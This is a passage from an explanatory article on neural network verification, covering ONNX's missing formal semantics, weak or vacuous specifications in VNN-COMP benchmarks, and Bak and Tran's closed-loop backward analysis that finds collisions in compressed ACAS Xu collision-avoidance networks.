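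ONNX remains a weak point because it has no formal definition. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that its documentation describes the convolution operation in a single sentence. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any network format must define, such as the values that each number type can take and the function that each network computes. A query has a precise meaning once someone supplies these definitions for a particular version of ONNX. Roy and colleagues checked the standard's consistency in the proof assistant Agda.

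Every benchmark set in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had a version in the new language, but some tools could not yet read all of it and used the old language instead. Declaring a number type makes a mismatch visible, but it does not make a verifier sound for that type.

### A correct proof of the wrong property

A precise query can still require too little of the network. A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust, since no change to an image can alter its label. If an engineer swaps the limits of an input by mistake and requires x₁ to be at least 1 and at most −1, the input set is empty, so every property holds.

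Choosing the input set is harder when a property should hold for the images or sentences that the network will receive in use, because usually no formula defines that set. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the usual substitute is a small region around each training example. A proof for these regions does not cover realistic inputs that lie between them.

The property a verifier checks can be far from the question its users want answered, as with the sentence classifiers in the competition. Their designers wanted to verify, among other things, that a filter recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. They generated variations of each sentence, converted them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around those lists. Of the 1,080 boxes in the competition, 662 contained a point that the network misclassified. But such a point may not correspond to any sentence, so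 it may not be a real failure. A proof that the network classifies every point in a box correctly also does not cover rewordings whose numbers fall outside that box.

ACAS Xu's third property, which forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead, has a similar weakness. A network that always advised "weak left" would satisfy it. In the cases the property covers, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, the required advice comes too late to keep them 500 feet apart.

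### From the network to the aircraft

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses the whole control loop of networks and aircraft under ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. It counts a state as unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. The aircraft start more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range.

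They applied backward analysis to a proxy that rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and heading to a grid before running the networks.

1. The program divides the unsafe states into small sets, about 1.27 million on the coarsest grid.
2. For each set, it computes exactly which states one second earlier could lead there with a given turn.
3. It runs the networks on the rounded versions of those states and keeps the states where they advise that turn.
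4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no states remain or it reaches a starting state.

If the backward search reaches a starting state, the rounded system is unsafe. The original system may still be safe, so Bak and Tran simulated it from that state. If it avoided the collision, they halved the grid spacing and tried again.

They usually found a collision of the original system in less than a minute. In one case, the networks issued a turn command as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In a third, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input caused the switch.

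Random simulation finds such cases much less often. In 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, an average of about 17 ended in a collision. With changing altitude, the average was 0.07. The own aircraft flew no faster than about 452 feet per second in any simulated collision, while the backward search found a collision at 964.

These collisions do not contradict the earlier proofs for the individual networks, because none of the ten properties covers how the aircraft move after a network gives advice. Bak and Tran analysed the networks but not the lookup table the networks were trained to imitate, so the collisions do not show whether the fault was already in the table or arose when it was compressed into networks.

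Bak and Tran also proved safety for a narrower range of conditions. If the own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system does not reach an unsafe state at any of its one-second steps. The proof checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. It does not apply to the original networks, because nobody has bounded the effect of the rounding, but engineers could deploy the rounding step with the networks.

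Even then, the proof would cover only the moments when the system acts, not the time between them. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. The assumption that the intruder flies straight is harder to remove, because a faster aircraft that manoeuvres on purpose can force a collision.
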